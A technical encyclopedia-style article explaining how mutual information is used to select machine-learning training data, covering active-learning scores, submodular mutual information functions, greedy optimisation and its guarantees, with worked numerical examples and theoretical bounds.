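# Mutual information as a criterion for selecting training data: submodular, stratified and active-learning approaches

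## Training-data selection and mutual information

Training-data selection is the choice of which examples a machine-learning model learns from when there are more than anyone wants to label or train on. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers have used it to guide training-data selection since the early 1990s, because a good training set ought to be informative. But they must also specify what the set should be informative about. Methods that go by the same name measure information between quite different pairs of things, so evidence for one method provides little support for the others.

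Training-data selection starts with a *pool* of candidate examples and a *budget* k, the maximum number that may go into the training set. The aim is to find the subset of k examples that yields the best model for some target task. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) studies a typical current case, with a pool of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning a language model, a budget of 0.5% of the pool, or 1,350 examples, and a handful of demonstrations of the skill the model should gain. The number of ways to pick 1,350 items out of 270,000 has about 3,690 digits, and the only direct way to compare two subsets is to train a model on each. Practical methods therefore choose examples using a score that takes less computation. One family of such scores is based on mutual information, and experiments are needed to determine how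 well any of them predicts the trained model's performance.

### Why people select

The cost of labelling data now varies enormously. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416, or about eight cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of ranking a pair of model responses by preference at roughly $1.30 with human labour and one to two cents with a fully automatic pipeline. Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for condensed-matter physicists. The cost argument for choosing carefully what to label is therefore much weaker than it used to be for simple tasks that a language model can annotate,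 but it still holds for tasks that need a specialist.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* that selection often draws on the same compute budget as training. Let α be the fraction of the full training tokens that the model still processes after selection, and ρ the compute used for selection as a fraction of one full training run. Selection followed by training uses less compute than a full run only when ρ < 1 − α. If a method keeps a fifth of the data and uses half a run to select it, the total is 0.7 of a run, but if selection takes 0.9 of a run, the total is 1.1. They apply the same calculation to D4, a 2023 method that removes near-duplicates from pretraining text. Training on the deduplicated data saved about 4,300 GPU hours, but computing the embeddings that D4 needs took about 888, so the net saving was about 3,412. Saving compute is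 weak evidence that a selection method is useful, since choosing a random subset takes almost none. The method should also outperform training on a random subset with the selector's compute spent on extra training.

Selecting training data is sometimes difficult because the interesting examples are rare. *Statistical Undersampling with Mutual Information and Support Points* (Mak, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses a credit-card dataset of 284,807 transactions, of which 0.18% are fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 transactions would contain about two frauds, and a classifier that never reported fraud would be right 99.82% of the time.

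The pool may also differ from the data the model will be used on. *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) gives the example of protein folding, where the proteins of interest may be complex human ones that are hard to crystallise, so only simpler proteins can be measured. Some labels in the pool may also be wrong. *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Yang and Weng, 2025) cites estimates of the share of wrong labels that range from 8.0% in ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs, to 38.5% in Clothing1M, a set of clothing images. Deep networks can memorise such errors.

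### Entropy, mutual information and PMI

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If a label Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and a label that one already knows for certain has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

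I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

In an invented set of 100 emails, the input X is whether an email contains a link, and the label Y is whether someone has marked it as spam. Each cell of the table gives the number of emails and, in brackets, a score explained below.

| | Spam | Not spam | Total |
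|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 30 (+0.63) | 10 (−0.88) | 40 |
| No link | 10 (−0.88) | 50 (+0.33) | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

An unread email has a 0.4 chance of being spam, so the entropy of the label is 0.673 nats. Among emails with a link, three in four are spam, and the entropy is 0.562. Among those without a link, one in six is spam, and the entropy is 0.451. Weighted by the shares of emails with and without a link, the average entropy is 0.4 × 0.562 + 0.6 × 0.451 = 0.495 nats. The mutual information between link and label is 0.673 − 0.495 = 0.178 nats, so knowing whether an email has a link removes about a quarter of the uncertainty.

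Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, breaks this total down into single input-label pairs:

PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if input and label were independent. For a spam email with a link it is ln(0.30 / (0.40 × 0.40)) = 0.63, and the other bracketed figures are calculated the same way. Mutual information is the mean of PMI over the data, so averaging the four scores, each weighted by its cell's share of the emails, gives 0.178 again. In practice the probabilities are unknown and a selector has to estimate them, which is a separate problem.

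The table shows two problems with selecting data by PMI. PMI also equals ln [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], so for the same p(y | x), a pair scores higher when its label is rarer. A link predicts spam less reliably (75%) than the absence of a link predicts a genuine email (83%), but the spam pair scores almost twice as high because spam is the less common label. Selecting the top-scoring emails would therefore pick spam first. Low scores are also ambiguous. Some of the 20 emails at −0.88 may have wrong labels, while others may be real spam without a link or real newsletters with one, and such unusual examples are sometimes the ones a model most needs.

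Conditional mutual information is the same quantity when a third variable Z is already known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

Suppose the email data has a second column that copies the first. The copy carries 0.178 nats about the label on its own, but none once the first column is known. Because of this redundancy, scoring candidates one by one can fill a budget with near-duplicates. Conditioning can also increase information. If the label is whether two fair coin tosses match, either toss alone carries no information about it, but once one is known the other carries the full 0.693 nats. Information therefore does not always show diminishing returns, which complicates building a subset one item at a time.

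### Information between what and what?

All these definitions require two random variables with a joint distribution. A pool of training examples has no obvious pair, so each method must define one, and the literature does not always distinguish between these choices. For instance, Yang and Weng's survey of earlier work cites both a stratified sampling method and a method built on submodular functions as support for mutual information as a principled selection criterion, although the two methods compute different quantities.

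A query set is a small collection of examples representing what the selected data should resemble or serve, such as Zhao and colleagues' handful of demonstrations. In *Submodular Combinatorial Information Measures with Applications in Machine Learning*, Iyer, Khargonkar and colleagues (2020) define the information between a subset A and a query set Q as f(A) + f(Q) − f(A ∪ Q). Here f is a submodular function, meaning a score for sets in which an added item counts for less the more the set already contains. When f is entropy, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. When f is something else, such as a sum of similarities between images, the items need not be random variables. The result then measures the overlap between A and Q as scored by f, and Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that it has no immediate statistical meaning.

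Whether this kind of selection needs labels depends on how the similarities are computed. *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) describes a method for choosing recordings to adapt a speech recogniser to an accent, without correct transcripts for either the candidates or the query set. The method of Zhao and colleagues does need labels, because it compares examples by their gradients (the change each would make to the model's weights in training), which depend on the recorded answer as well as the question.

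Mak and colleagues start from a table of 272 patient records with 15 features, about 30% of them from patients with breast cancer. They compute the mutual information between every pair of records in the majority class and use these values to cluster the records into four strata. They then sample at random from each stratum until the majority class is as small as the minority. Mutual information serves here as a measure of how similar two patients are, and no step maximises it. The measure is noisy because each estimate rests on at most 15 pairs of feature values. The method needs class labels from the start to identify the majority class.

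In *active learning*, the mutual information is between a label and the model's parameters or predictions. A selector chooses unlabelled examples for annotation, usually in rounds with retraining in between. The model has a probability distribution over its parameters Ω instead of one fixed setting. The score for a candidate input x, known as BALD, is I(Ω; Y | x, D), the conditional mutual information between the parameters and the still unknown label Y, given the data D collected so far. A related score, EPIG, replaces the parameters with the model's predictions on target inputs. Kirsch and colleagues recommend EPIG when the pool of candidates differs from the target inputs.

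Neither score requires the label, because both average over the labels to which the model assigns some probability. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling*, distinguish this case from what they call active sampling, where the labels already exist and the purpose is to save training time. The formulas for active sampling look almost identical, but they use the actual label instead of averaging, so a wrong label directly affects the score.

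**An input and its recorded label.** This is the PMI from the email table. Yang and Weng score every labelled example this way and discard those with the lowest scores, reasoning that a wrong label weakens the statistical dependence between an image and its class. The method needs a recorded label for every candidate, but the labels don't have to be correct, since the score is meant to detect wrong ones.

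| Information between | Source | Use of the score | Label needed before selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subset and a query set | Iyer and colleagues | Choose the subset that scores highest | No, if similarities come from inputs alone; yes, or a model's guess at it, if they come from gradients |
| One data row and another | Mak and colleagues | Group similar rows, then sample from each group | Yes, the class of every row |
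| A label and the model's parameters or predictions | Kirsch and colleagues | Send the highest-scoring inputs to an annotator | No |
| An input and its recorded label | Yang and Weng | Drop the lowest-scoring pairs | Yes, but it may be wrong |

### Where the idea came from

Information about a model's parameters has the longest history of the four. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's theory of communication to experiments. He started from a prior probability distribution over the unknown parameters and valued an experiment by how much its result should reduce that uncertainty. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is knowledge rather than a decision. Asking for the label of one more example is an experiment in this sense, and MacKay (1992) made the connection in *Information-based objective functions for active data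 selection*. He showed that three choices of what to gain information about lead to different selection criteria. One of them, which he called mean marginal information gain, is now known as EPIG. He also named what he thought might be the main weakness of all three, which is that they assume the truth is among the hypotheses the model can express. Statisticians also distinguished information about parameters from information about predictions, and Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) compared the two measures in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*.

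The submodular approach began from the fact that the entropy of a set of random variables is a submodular function. By 1997 mathematicians had shown that some monotone submodular functions are not the entropy of any set of random variables. Iyer and colleagues replaced entropy with a general monotone submodular function f in the definitions of mutual information and conditional mutual information. William Cunningham had already studied the two-set version in 1983 under the name "connectivity function", and Andrew Guillory and Jeff Bilmes had used an equivalent objective for active learning in 2011. The substitution makes it possible to choose a function that behaves well. Ordinary mutual information with a fixed target does not always have diminishing returns, as in the example of the two coins, but the submodular version does for several useful choices of f, including one that rewards a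 subset for containing a close match to every example.

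## Submodular mutual information and the greedy algorithm

Iyer and colleagues' definition lets any submodular function stand in for entropy. Submodular functions are attractive here because a simple algorithm can maximise them approximately, even over a very large pool. Let f be a score for sets of examples. The gain from adding an example j to a set A is

f(j | A) = f(A ∪ {j}) − f(A).

The function is submodular if f(j | A) ≥ f(j | B) whenever B contains all of A and j lies outside B. It is monotone if no gain is negative. The number of bird species in a set of photographs has both properties. A photograph of a robin adds one species to an empty set and none to a set that already has a robin.

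The greedy algorithm starts from the empty set, computes the gain of every candidate in the pool, adds the one with the largest gain, and repeats until it has k examples. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if f is monotone and submodular and gives the empty set a score of zero, the greedy subset scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score that any k examples can reach.

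If the current set scores below the best set of k items by some gap, adding all k members of the best set would close it. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them must have a gain of at least 1/k of it. Greedy picks an item at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap remains, which is below 1/e for every k. With a budget of two, at most a quarter remains, so greedy reaches at least 75% of the best score.

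Greedy usually does much better than this. *Submodlib* (Kaushal, Ramakrishnan and Iyer, 2022), a paper on a software library for submodular selection, reports that greedy solutions often come within 90% of the optimum. But all of these percentages refer to the score f, not to how good the resulting training set is.

### When greedy selection fails

Ordinary mutual information with a fixed target is monotone but, as the two coin tosses showed, it need not have diminishing returns. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give the same example with two independent fair bits, X and Y, and their XOR, Z, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Only the two bits together give any information about Z.

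The effect on greedy selection can be severe. If a third candidate W is a noisy copy of Z that agrees with it 60% of the time, W has 0.020 nats of mutual information with Z. With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm picks W first, because X and Y each have zero mutual information with Z on their own. Neither X nor Y then adds anything, since each is still independent of Z given W. The greedy algorithm ends with 0.020 nats out of a possible 0.693, about 3%, and this share approaches zero as W gets noisier.

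Krause and Guestrin also show that this cannot happen when the candidates are independent of each other given the target, because the information they carry about the target is then submodular. Temperature sensors with unrelated errors meet this condition, but X and Y do not, because given Z each bit determines the other. A recent application is *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026), which selects examples for a system that turns questions into database queries. It scores a set by how much information noisy annotations of its members carry about underlying correctness values across the pool, and this score is monotone and submodular.

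SMI can fail in the same way. Iyer and colleagues prove that I_f(A; Q) is monotone in A for every submodular f. The gain from adding j to A is

f(j | A) − f(j | A ∪ Q),

which is the amount by which the query set reduces what j would add. Submodularity of f makes this difference non-negative. However, both terms get smaller as A grows, so their difference can go either way, and SMI need not be submodular.

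Iyer and colleagues prove that SMI is submodular in A for every query set exactly when the second difference of f, f(j | A ∪ {i}) − f(j | A), never decreases as A grows. This second difference is the change in j's gain when i joins the set, and it is never positive for a submodular f. The condition means that the overlap between any two examples cannot increase as the set around them grows.

Facility location, which scores a set by how well its members represent the whole pool, meets the condition. So does set cover, the total weight of the concepts a set covers. The function f(A) = min(|A|, c), which counts examples up to a cap c, does not. With c = 2 and three items x, y and z, the SMI between {z} and either {x} or {y} is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, but between {z} and {x, y} it is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. This is the same as the XOR example, where the entropy of any one of X, Y and Z is 1 bit and that of any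 two, or of all three, is 2 bits, so the entropy is min(|A|, 2). Asnani, Bilmes and Iyer (2021), in *Independence Properties of Generalized Submodular Information Measures*, give the same construction for larger sets.

Iyer and colleagues show that the condition cannot be dropped in general, because if f can be any submodular function, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of the best SMI.

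### Five versions of the score

*PRISM* (Kothawade, Kaushal and colleagues, 2021) derives SMI for several choices of f and adds parameters that adjust the trade-offs. The resulting family of functions is also called PRISM. In the formulas below, V is the pool, S_ij is the similarity between examples i and j, and S_A is the matrix of similarities among the members of A.

| Version | Score of subset A for query set Q | Submodular in A? |
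|---|---|---|
| Graph cut (GCMI) | 2λ Σ_{i∈A} Σ_{j∈Q} S_ij | Yes |
| Facility location over the queries (FLQMI) | Σ_{j∈Q} max_{i∈A} S_ij + η Σ_{i∈A} max_{j∈Q} S_ij | Yes |
| Facility location over the pool (FLVMI) | Σ_{i∈V} min( max_{j∈A} S_ij , η max_{j∈Q} S_ij ) | Yes |
| Log-determinant (LogDetMI) | ln det S_A − ln det( S_A − η² S_AQ S_Q⁻¹ S_AQᵀ ) | Not always |
| Concave over modular (COM) | η Σ_{i∈A} ψ( Σ_{j∈Q} S_ij ) + Σ_{j∈Q} ψ( Σ_{i∈A} S_ij ) | Yes |

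**GCMI** comes from the graph-cut function, which takes a set's similarity to the pool and subtracts λ times the similarity among the set's own members. In f(A) + f(Q) − f(A ∪ Q), the pool-similarity terms cancel, as do the penalties for pairs within A, leaving only the pairs with one member in A and one in Q. Without the penalty within A, GCMI doesn't discourage near-duplicates. Each example contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the set, so the greedy algorithm picks the k candidates with the highest total similarity to the queries, and this subset is exactly optimal. The constant λ multiplies every score equally and doesn't affect the choice.

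**FLVMI** uses the facility-location function, f(A) = Σ_{i∈V} max_{j∈A} S_ij, which sums each pool example's similarity to the closest member of A. For a single pool example, the SMI formula adds the best match in A to the best match in Q and subtracts the larger of the two, which leaves the smaller. Each pool example therefore contributes its similarity to the closest member of A, up to a cap set by its similarity to the closest query. Once every pool example has reached its cap, selecting more examples can't raise the score, and Kothawade and colleagues call the function saturated.

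Facility location is an entropy, and *Explicit Entropic Constructions for Coverage, Facility Location, and Graph Cuts* (2026) gives random variables that produce it. A simple version attaches a stack of independent random variables to each pool example i and lets candidate j reveal variables from the bottom of the stack until their total entropy reaches S_ij. For each i, a set of candidates then reveals as much as its member most similar to i, which gives the maximum in the formula. So FLVMI with η = 1 is a mutual information, but between variables constructed from the similarity scores. It does not measure how much a training set reduces uncertainty about labels.

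**FLQMI** applies facility location to the pool and the queries together, with similarity set to zero between different pool examples and between different queries. The result has two terms. The first measures coverage by adding up each query's similarity to its best match in A. The second, weighted by the parameter η, measures relevance by adding up each selected example's similarity to its best match among the queries.

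**COM** also has a part for the queries and a part for the selected examples, but it replaces the best match with a concave function ψ, such as the square root, of the total similarity. A second match for the same query therefore still adds to the score, but by less. The underlying f is submodular only for certain pairs of sets, but Kothawade and colleagues prove that the resulting score is still non-negative and monotone.

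**LogDetMI** is based on the log-determinant of a set's similarity matrix, which is large when the set's members differ from one another. The entropy of jointly Gaussian variables likewise increases with the log-determinant of their covariance matrix. With η = 1, LogDetMI is twice the ordinary mutual information between two groups of jointly Gaussian variables whose covariances are the similarities.

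This also means that LogDetMI can have increasing returns. Suppose two candidates are unrelated to each other and each has a similarity of 0.7 to a single query. Either candidate alone scores −ln(1 − 0.49) = 0.67, and both together score −ln(1 − 0.98) = 3.91, so the second adds almost five times as much as the first. The 63% guarantee does not apply here, but a weaker one may. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses a known bound of 1 − e^(−γ) for monotone scores that are not submodular, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the score is to submodular. For these two candidates γ is 0.34 and the bound is 29%. For the XOR example both γ and the bound are zero.

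### A worked example

Suppose a pool has four examples, the query set has two, and the budget is k = 2. The pool examples have the following similarities to the queries.

| | q1 | q2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Examples a and b are near-duplicates that both resemble q1, c is the only good match for q2, and d resembles neither. GCMI with λ = 1 gives the pair a and b a score of 2 × (1.0 + 0.95) = 3.9 and the pair a and c a score of 2 × (1.0 + 0.8) = 3.6, so maximizing it selects the near-duplicates and leaves q2 without a good match.

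With FLQMI and η = 1, greedy selects a and c instead. It starts with a, which scores 1.9, the sum of its similarities to the two queries (0.9 and 0.1) and its own best match (0.9). Adding b doesn't improve the best match for either query, so the gain is only b's own best match, 0.85. Adding c raises the best match for q2 from 0.1 to 0.7 and adds c's own best match of 0.7, for a gain of 1.3. The total is 3.2 for a and c, compared with 2.75 for a and b.

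FLVMI and LogDetMI also need the similarities within the pool. Let a and b have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and every other pair a similarity of 0.1, with the two queries unrelated. With η = 1 and the square root as ψ, the five scores are:

| | a and b | a and c |
|---|---|---|
| GCMI | 3.90 | 3.60 |
| FLQMI | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| FLVMI | 1.95 | 2.55 |
| LogDetMI | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| COM | 3.74 | 3.79 |

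Only GCMI prefers the near-duplicates, though COM comes close. Under FLVMI, b adds nothing to a, because a already represents b up to its cap.

Raising η changes the outcome for some of these functions. FLQMI scores the pair a and b at 1.0 + 1.75η and the pair a and c at 1.6 + 1.6η, so it switches to the near-duplicates once η exceeds 4. COM switches at about 1.55. Values of η are therefore not comparable across functions, and a setting that suits one may be extreme for another.

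Kothawade and colleagues tested the effect of η on ten synthetic datasets of 100 two-dimensional points, each with eight queries, selecting between 5 and 40 points. Larger values tended to raise relevance (the share of selected points that matched some query) and lower coverage (the share of queries matched by some selected point). With fixed parameters, GCMI favored relevance most strongly, and FLVMI favored coverage and diversity most strongly.

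For FLVMI this pattern cannot hold indefinitely. A larger η raises the caps, and once every cap is higher than any similarity in the pool, the queries no longer affect the score. In the example this has happened by η = 10, where FLVMI gives a and d the same score as a and c, 3.05, although d resembles neither query. Someone who raises η to get more relevant data may instead get a sample that represents the pool.

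### From the pool to a retrained model

The formulas take similarities as given. Kothawade and colleagues use them for a model that performs badly on some kind of input, such as a detector that misses cars at night. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model on a small labelled seed set.
2. Represent every pool example and every query as a vector, using the trained model.
3. Compute the similarities between the vectors.
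4. Run the greedy algorithm on the chosen score until it has k examples.
5. Have annotators label those k examples.
6. Retrain the model on the seed set and the new examples together.

The vector can be an ordinary feature representation. Kothawade and colleagues use the example's gradient, restricted to the weights of the model's last layer. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, let h be the features that go into the last layer, p the predicted class probabilities, and y a vector with a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. The inner product of two such gradients is then

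S_ij = [ (p_i − y_i) · (p_j − y_j) ] × [ h_i · h_j ].

The first factor compares the model's errors and the second compares features, so two examples count as similar if the model makes similar errors on them and their features are similar. The errors depend on labels, which the pool does not have, so for pool examples the method uses the hypothesised label, the class to which the model gives the highest probability. A wrong hypothesised label changes the similarity even though the features stay the same.

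The choice of similarity measure also affects which examples are selected. If the model gives its hypothesised label a probability of 99%, then p − y is close to zero, and so is the example's inner product with any other. Inner products therefore favour examples the model is unsure about. The earlier *Submodular Mutual Information for Targeted Data Subset Selection* (Kothawade, Kaushal and colleagues, 2021) uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradients and so removes most of this preference. It also allows an extra term that rewards diversity, which helps GCMI in particular.

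Inner products and cosines can both be negative, which affects the guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that facility location is monotone and submodular when the similarities are non-negative. With raw gradient similarities, even GCMI stops being monotone, because adding a candidate whose total similarity to the queries is negative lowers the score. The similarities have to be clipped or rescaled first for the 63% bound to hold.

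### Memory and time

GCMI, FLQMI and COM use the similarity between each candidate and each query. FLVMI and LogDetMI also use similarities between pool examples, and Kothawade and colleagues compute the full matrix of these. In one of their experiments, with a pool of 24,300 images and ten queries, FLQMI needs 243,000 similarities. FLVMI needs about 590 million, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. With ten queries and a pool of 270,000, the size in Zhao and colleagues' study, there would be 2.7 million query similarities, while the full matrix would have 73 billion entries and take up 292 gigabytes.

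One remedy is to split the pool. Kothawade and colleagues suggest chunks of 10,000 to 20,000 examples, each with a proportional share of the budget. A pool of 270,000 with a budget of 1,350 would make 18 chunks of 15,000, with 75 picks each. The full matrix for one chunk takes 0.9 gigabytes. However, the algorithm cannot compare examples in different chunks, so it may select 18 near-duplicates, one from each. It must also pick 75 examples from every chunk, even one with no relevant examples. Another remedy, available in Submodlib, is to keep only each example's nearest neighbours and treat all other similarities as zero, at some loss of accuracy.

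The algorithm's running time depends on how many gains it computes and how long each takes. *A Memoization Framework for Scaling Submodular Optimization to Large Scale Problems* (2019) speeds up each computation by storing a running summary of the selected set. For FLQMI, the summary is each query's highest similarity to any selected example, so computing a candidate's gain takes only one comparison per query, regardless of the set's size. Plain greedy still computes about n × k gains to select k examples from a pool of n, or about 364 million when n = 270,000 and k = 1,350.

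Lazy greedy avoids most of this work by reusing old gains. Under diminishing returns, a candidate's gain from an earlier step is an upper bound on its current gain. The algorithm sorts candidates by these bounds and recomputes only the top candidate's gain. If the new gain is at least as large as every other bound, no other candidate can do better, so the algorithm selects that candidate without recomputing the rest. The result is the same as with plain greedy, apart from ties. If the score isn't submodular, however, an old gain may not be an upper bound. In the LogDetMI case above, the second candidate's gain rises from 0.67 to 3.24 once the first is in the set, so lazy greedy could pass it over.

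*Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2014) introduces stochastic greedy, which looks at only a random sample of (n/k) ln(1/ε) candidates at each step. Each sample contains at least one member of the best subset with probability of about 1 − ε, which gives a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε on average. With ε = 0.01, the pool of 270,000 needs samples of 921 candidates and about 1.2 million gain computations in total, nearly 300 times fewer than plain greedy, and the guarantee drops from 63% to 62%. Over the 1,350 steps, each example has about a 99% chance of appearing in at least one sample, so even rare relevant examples are likely to be considered.

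The fastest variant depends on the size of the problem. Kaushal and colleagues timed four variants on 500 artificial points. Plain greedy took 3.93 seconds, stochastic greedy 1.17, lazy greedy 0.417, and a combination of stochastic and lazy greedy, which applies lazy updates within each random sample, 0.405. They rank stochastic greedy ahead of lazy greedy in their text, but lazy greedy was faster in this test. Their ranking does hold on larger problems. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues found that stochastic greedy needed far fewer evaluations than lazy greedy on 10,000 small images while reaching practically the same score, and they could not run lazy greedy on 50,000 images.

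## What a high submodular score guarantees

The 63% bound on greedy selection is useful only if a high score implies something about the selected examples. It might imply that many of them are relevant and every query has a close match, or that they carry information about the queries in Shannon's sense, as the name "mutual information" suggests. It might also imply that a model trained on them makes few errors, which is usually the purpose of selecting data. A high score can imply any one of these without the others.

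### Relevance and coverage

Beck, Pham and Iyer (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Submodular Information Measures for Targeted Data Subset Selection*, derive bounds that connect GCMI, FLQMI, FLVMI and COM to relevance and coverage. They divide the pool into target examples, such as night-time photographs, and non-target examples, and assume all similarities lie between 0 and 1. Relevance is χ, the number of target examples in the subset. Coverage is the similarity between a query and its best match in the subset, averaged over the queries.

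The bound for GCMI is the simplest. Dividing the score by 2λ|Q| gives g, the sum of the selected examples' average similarities to the queries. Suppose that this average lies between l_T and u_T for every target example and between l_N and u_N for every non-target example. With k selected examples, g is at most χu_T + (k − χ)u_N and at least χl_T + (k − χ)l_N. Solving for χ gives

(g − k u_N) / (u_T − u_N) ≤ χ ≤ (g − k l_N) / (l_T − l_N).

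The derivation requires l_T > l_N and u_T > u_N. The two ranges may overlap, but the bounds are then looser. If target examples average between 0.7 and 0.9 and non-target examples between 0.1 and 0.3, a subset of five with g = 3.5 must contain at least four target examples. If the ranges are 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6, the same g guarantees only two target examples. GCMI tracks relevance because it sums one number per selected example, which is high for target examples and low for the others when the two groups are well separated.

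GCMI does not track coverage, because its sum does not depend on which query an example resembles. Beck and colleagues' lower bound on coverage is g − χu_T − (k − χ)u_N. Since g is at most χu_T + (k − χ)u_N, this bound never exceeds zero and so does not guarantee any coverage. In the earlier example with two queries, GCMI scored the near-duplicates a and b, whose coverage is 0.5, above a and c, whose coverage is 0.8.

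FLVMI's strength is instead coverage. Its sum runs over the whole pool, but non-target examples that are unlike the queries have low caps and contribute little, so most of the score reflects how well the subset represents the target examples. But because the sum includes non-target examples, a high score guarantees less about relevance. The lower bound on χ subtracts the number of non-target examples multiplied by their highest cap. With 900 non-target examples and a cap of 0.1, this comes to 90, while each selected target example accounts for at most 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a subset of five.

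The bounds for FLQMI depend on the budget and the number of queries but not on the size of the pool. For COM, Beck and colleagues prove the weaker result that the score lies between two functions that both increase with χ.

They also ran simulations in which they generated clusters of points from Gaussian distributions, made one or two of the clusters the target, and drew random subsets of five points so that every possible number of target points was equally common. They then computed the rank correlation between the score and each measure of quality. A correlation of 1 means the score and the measure rank the subsets identically.

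| Score | Relevance, one target cluster | Relevance, two | Coverage, one target cluster | Coverage, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLVMI | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FLQMI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GCMI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| COM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The coverage correlation for GCMI falls from 0.82 with one target cluster to 0.58 with two. With one cluster, almost any target point is close to all the queries, but with two, a subset can score well by taking all its points from one cluster. The FLVMI coverage figures are not quite comparable with the rest, because Beck and colleagues measured them on the unselected target points instead of the queries.

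Raising η from 1 to 10 had the expected effect on FLQMI, increasing the correlation with relevance from 0.97 to 1.00 and reducing the correlation with coverage from 0.93 to 0.84. For FLVMI, the correlation with relevance was 0.87 at η = 1 and η = 3 but fell to 0.83 at η = 10, which fits the earlier observation that a very large η removes the influence of the queries.

These correlations probably overstate how useful the scores are in practice. Subsets with zero to five target points are easy to tell apart, but a greedy algorithm selects one of the highest-scoring subsets, where the differences are smaller. The bounds also depend on the extreme similarities in each group, which nobody can compute without knowing which pool examples are targets. They therefore help explain how the scores behave but cannot guarantee the quality of a particular selection. A single non-target example that closely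 resembles the queries raises u_N, and the greedy algorithm is likely to select it early.

### Mutual information in Shannon's sense

Iyer and colleagues defined SMI without claiming a statistical meaning for it. *Explicit Entropic Constructions for Coverage, Facility Location, and Graph Cuts*, a January 2026 paper by Iyer alone, gives it one for several common functions. The paper constructs one random variable per example so that, for every set A, the joint entropy of the variables for A equals f(A). SMI is then the ordinary mutual information between the variables for A and those for Q. Such variables do not always exist, although with up to three examples every monotone submodular function with f(∅) = 0 is an entropy or a limit of entropies.

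For facility location, the variables come from the stacks described earlier. Suppose a pool photograph has similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 to three candidates x, y and z. Its stack has three independent variables, whose entropies are the gaps between successive similarities:

- B₁ has entropy 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.
- B₂ has entropy 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
- B₃ has entropy 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

Candidate z consists of B₃ alone, y of B₂ and B₃, and x of all three. Their entropies are therefore 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the original similarities. Since each candidate contains the smaller ones, the joint entropy of any set equals the entropy of its largest member. The mutual information between y and z is the entropy of B₃, the only part they share. This is 0.1, the smaller of their two similarities, which matches the minimum in the FLVMI formula.

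The construction for set cover gives each concept an independent variable whose entropy is the concept's weight, and each example consists of the variables for its concepts. For graph cut, every pair of examples with similarity w shares one variable with entropy 2λw, and each example in the pair also has a private variable with entropy (1 − 2λ)w. The mutual information between the two examples is therefore 2λw, which matches the GCMI formula. The private variable's entropy would be negative for λ above 1/2, so the proof covers only λ ≤ 1/2. It also requires symmetric, non-negative similarities. The limit on λ does not affect selection, because λ does not change the order of GCMI scores.

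The paper concludes that the information-theoretic language is "literal rather than metaphorical". This is correct for these functions, so theorems about Shannon information also apply to the scores. But the variables are built from the similarities, so multiplying every similarity by ten multiplies the mutual information by ten, although the data have not changed. Shuffling all the labels in the pool would not change a score based on feature similarities from a fixed model, even though a model trained on the shuffled labels would learn nothing useful about the classes. Gradient similarities do depend on labels, but the score still measures overlap between examples as described by the similarity matrix.

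The facility-location theorem extends to η and FLQMI, although neither appears in the proofs. The theorem requires only that the similarities be non-negative. FLVMI with η is facility location with every similarity to a query multiplied by η, which keeps the similarities non-negative. FLQMI, as Kothawade and colleagues derive it, is facility location over the pool and the queries together. Multiplying the terms for pool examples by η gives the weighted version, which is also a mutual information if the similarities between pool examples and queries lie between 0 and 1. However, scores at different values of η, such as 1 and 2, measure information between different variables.

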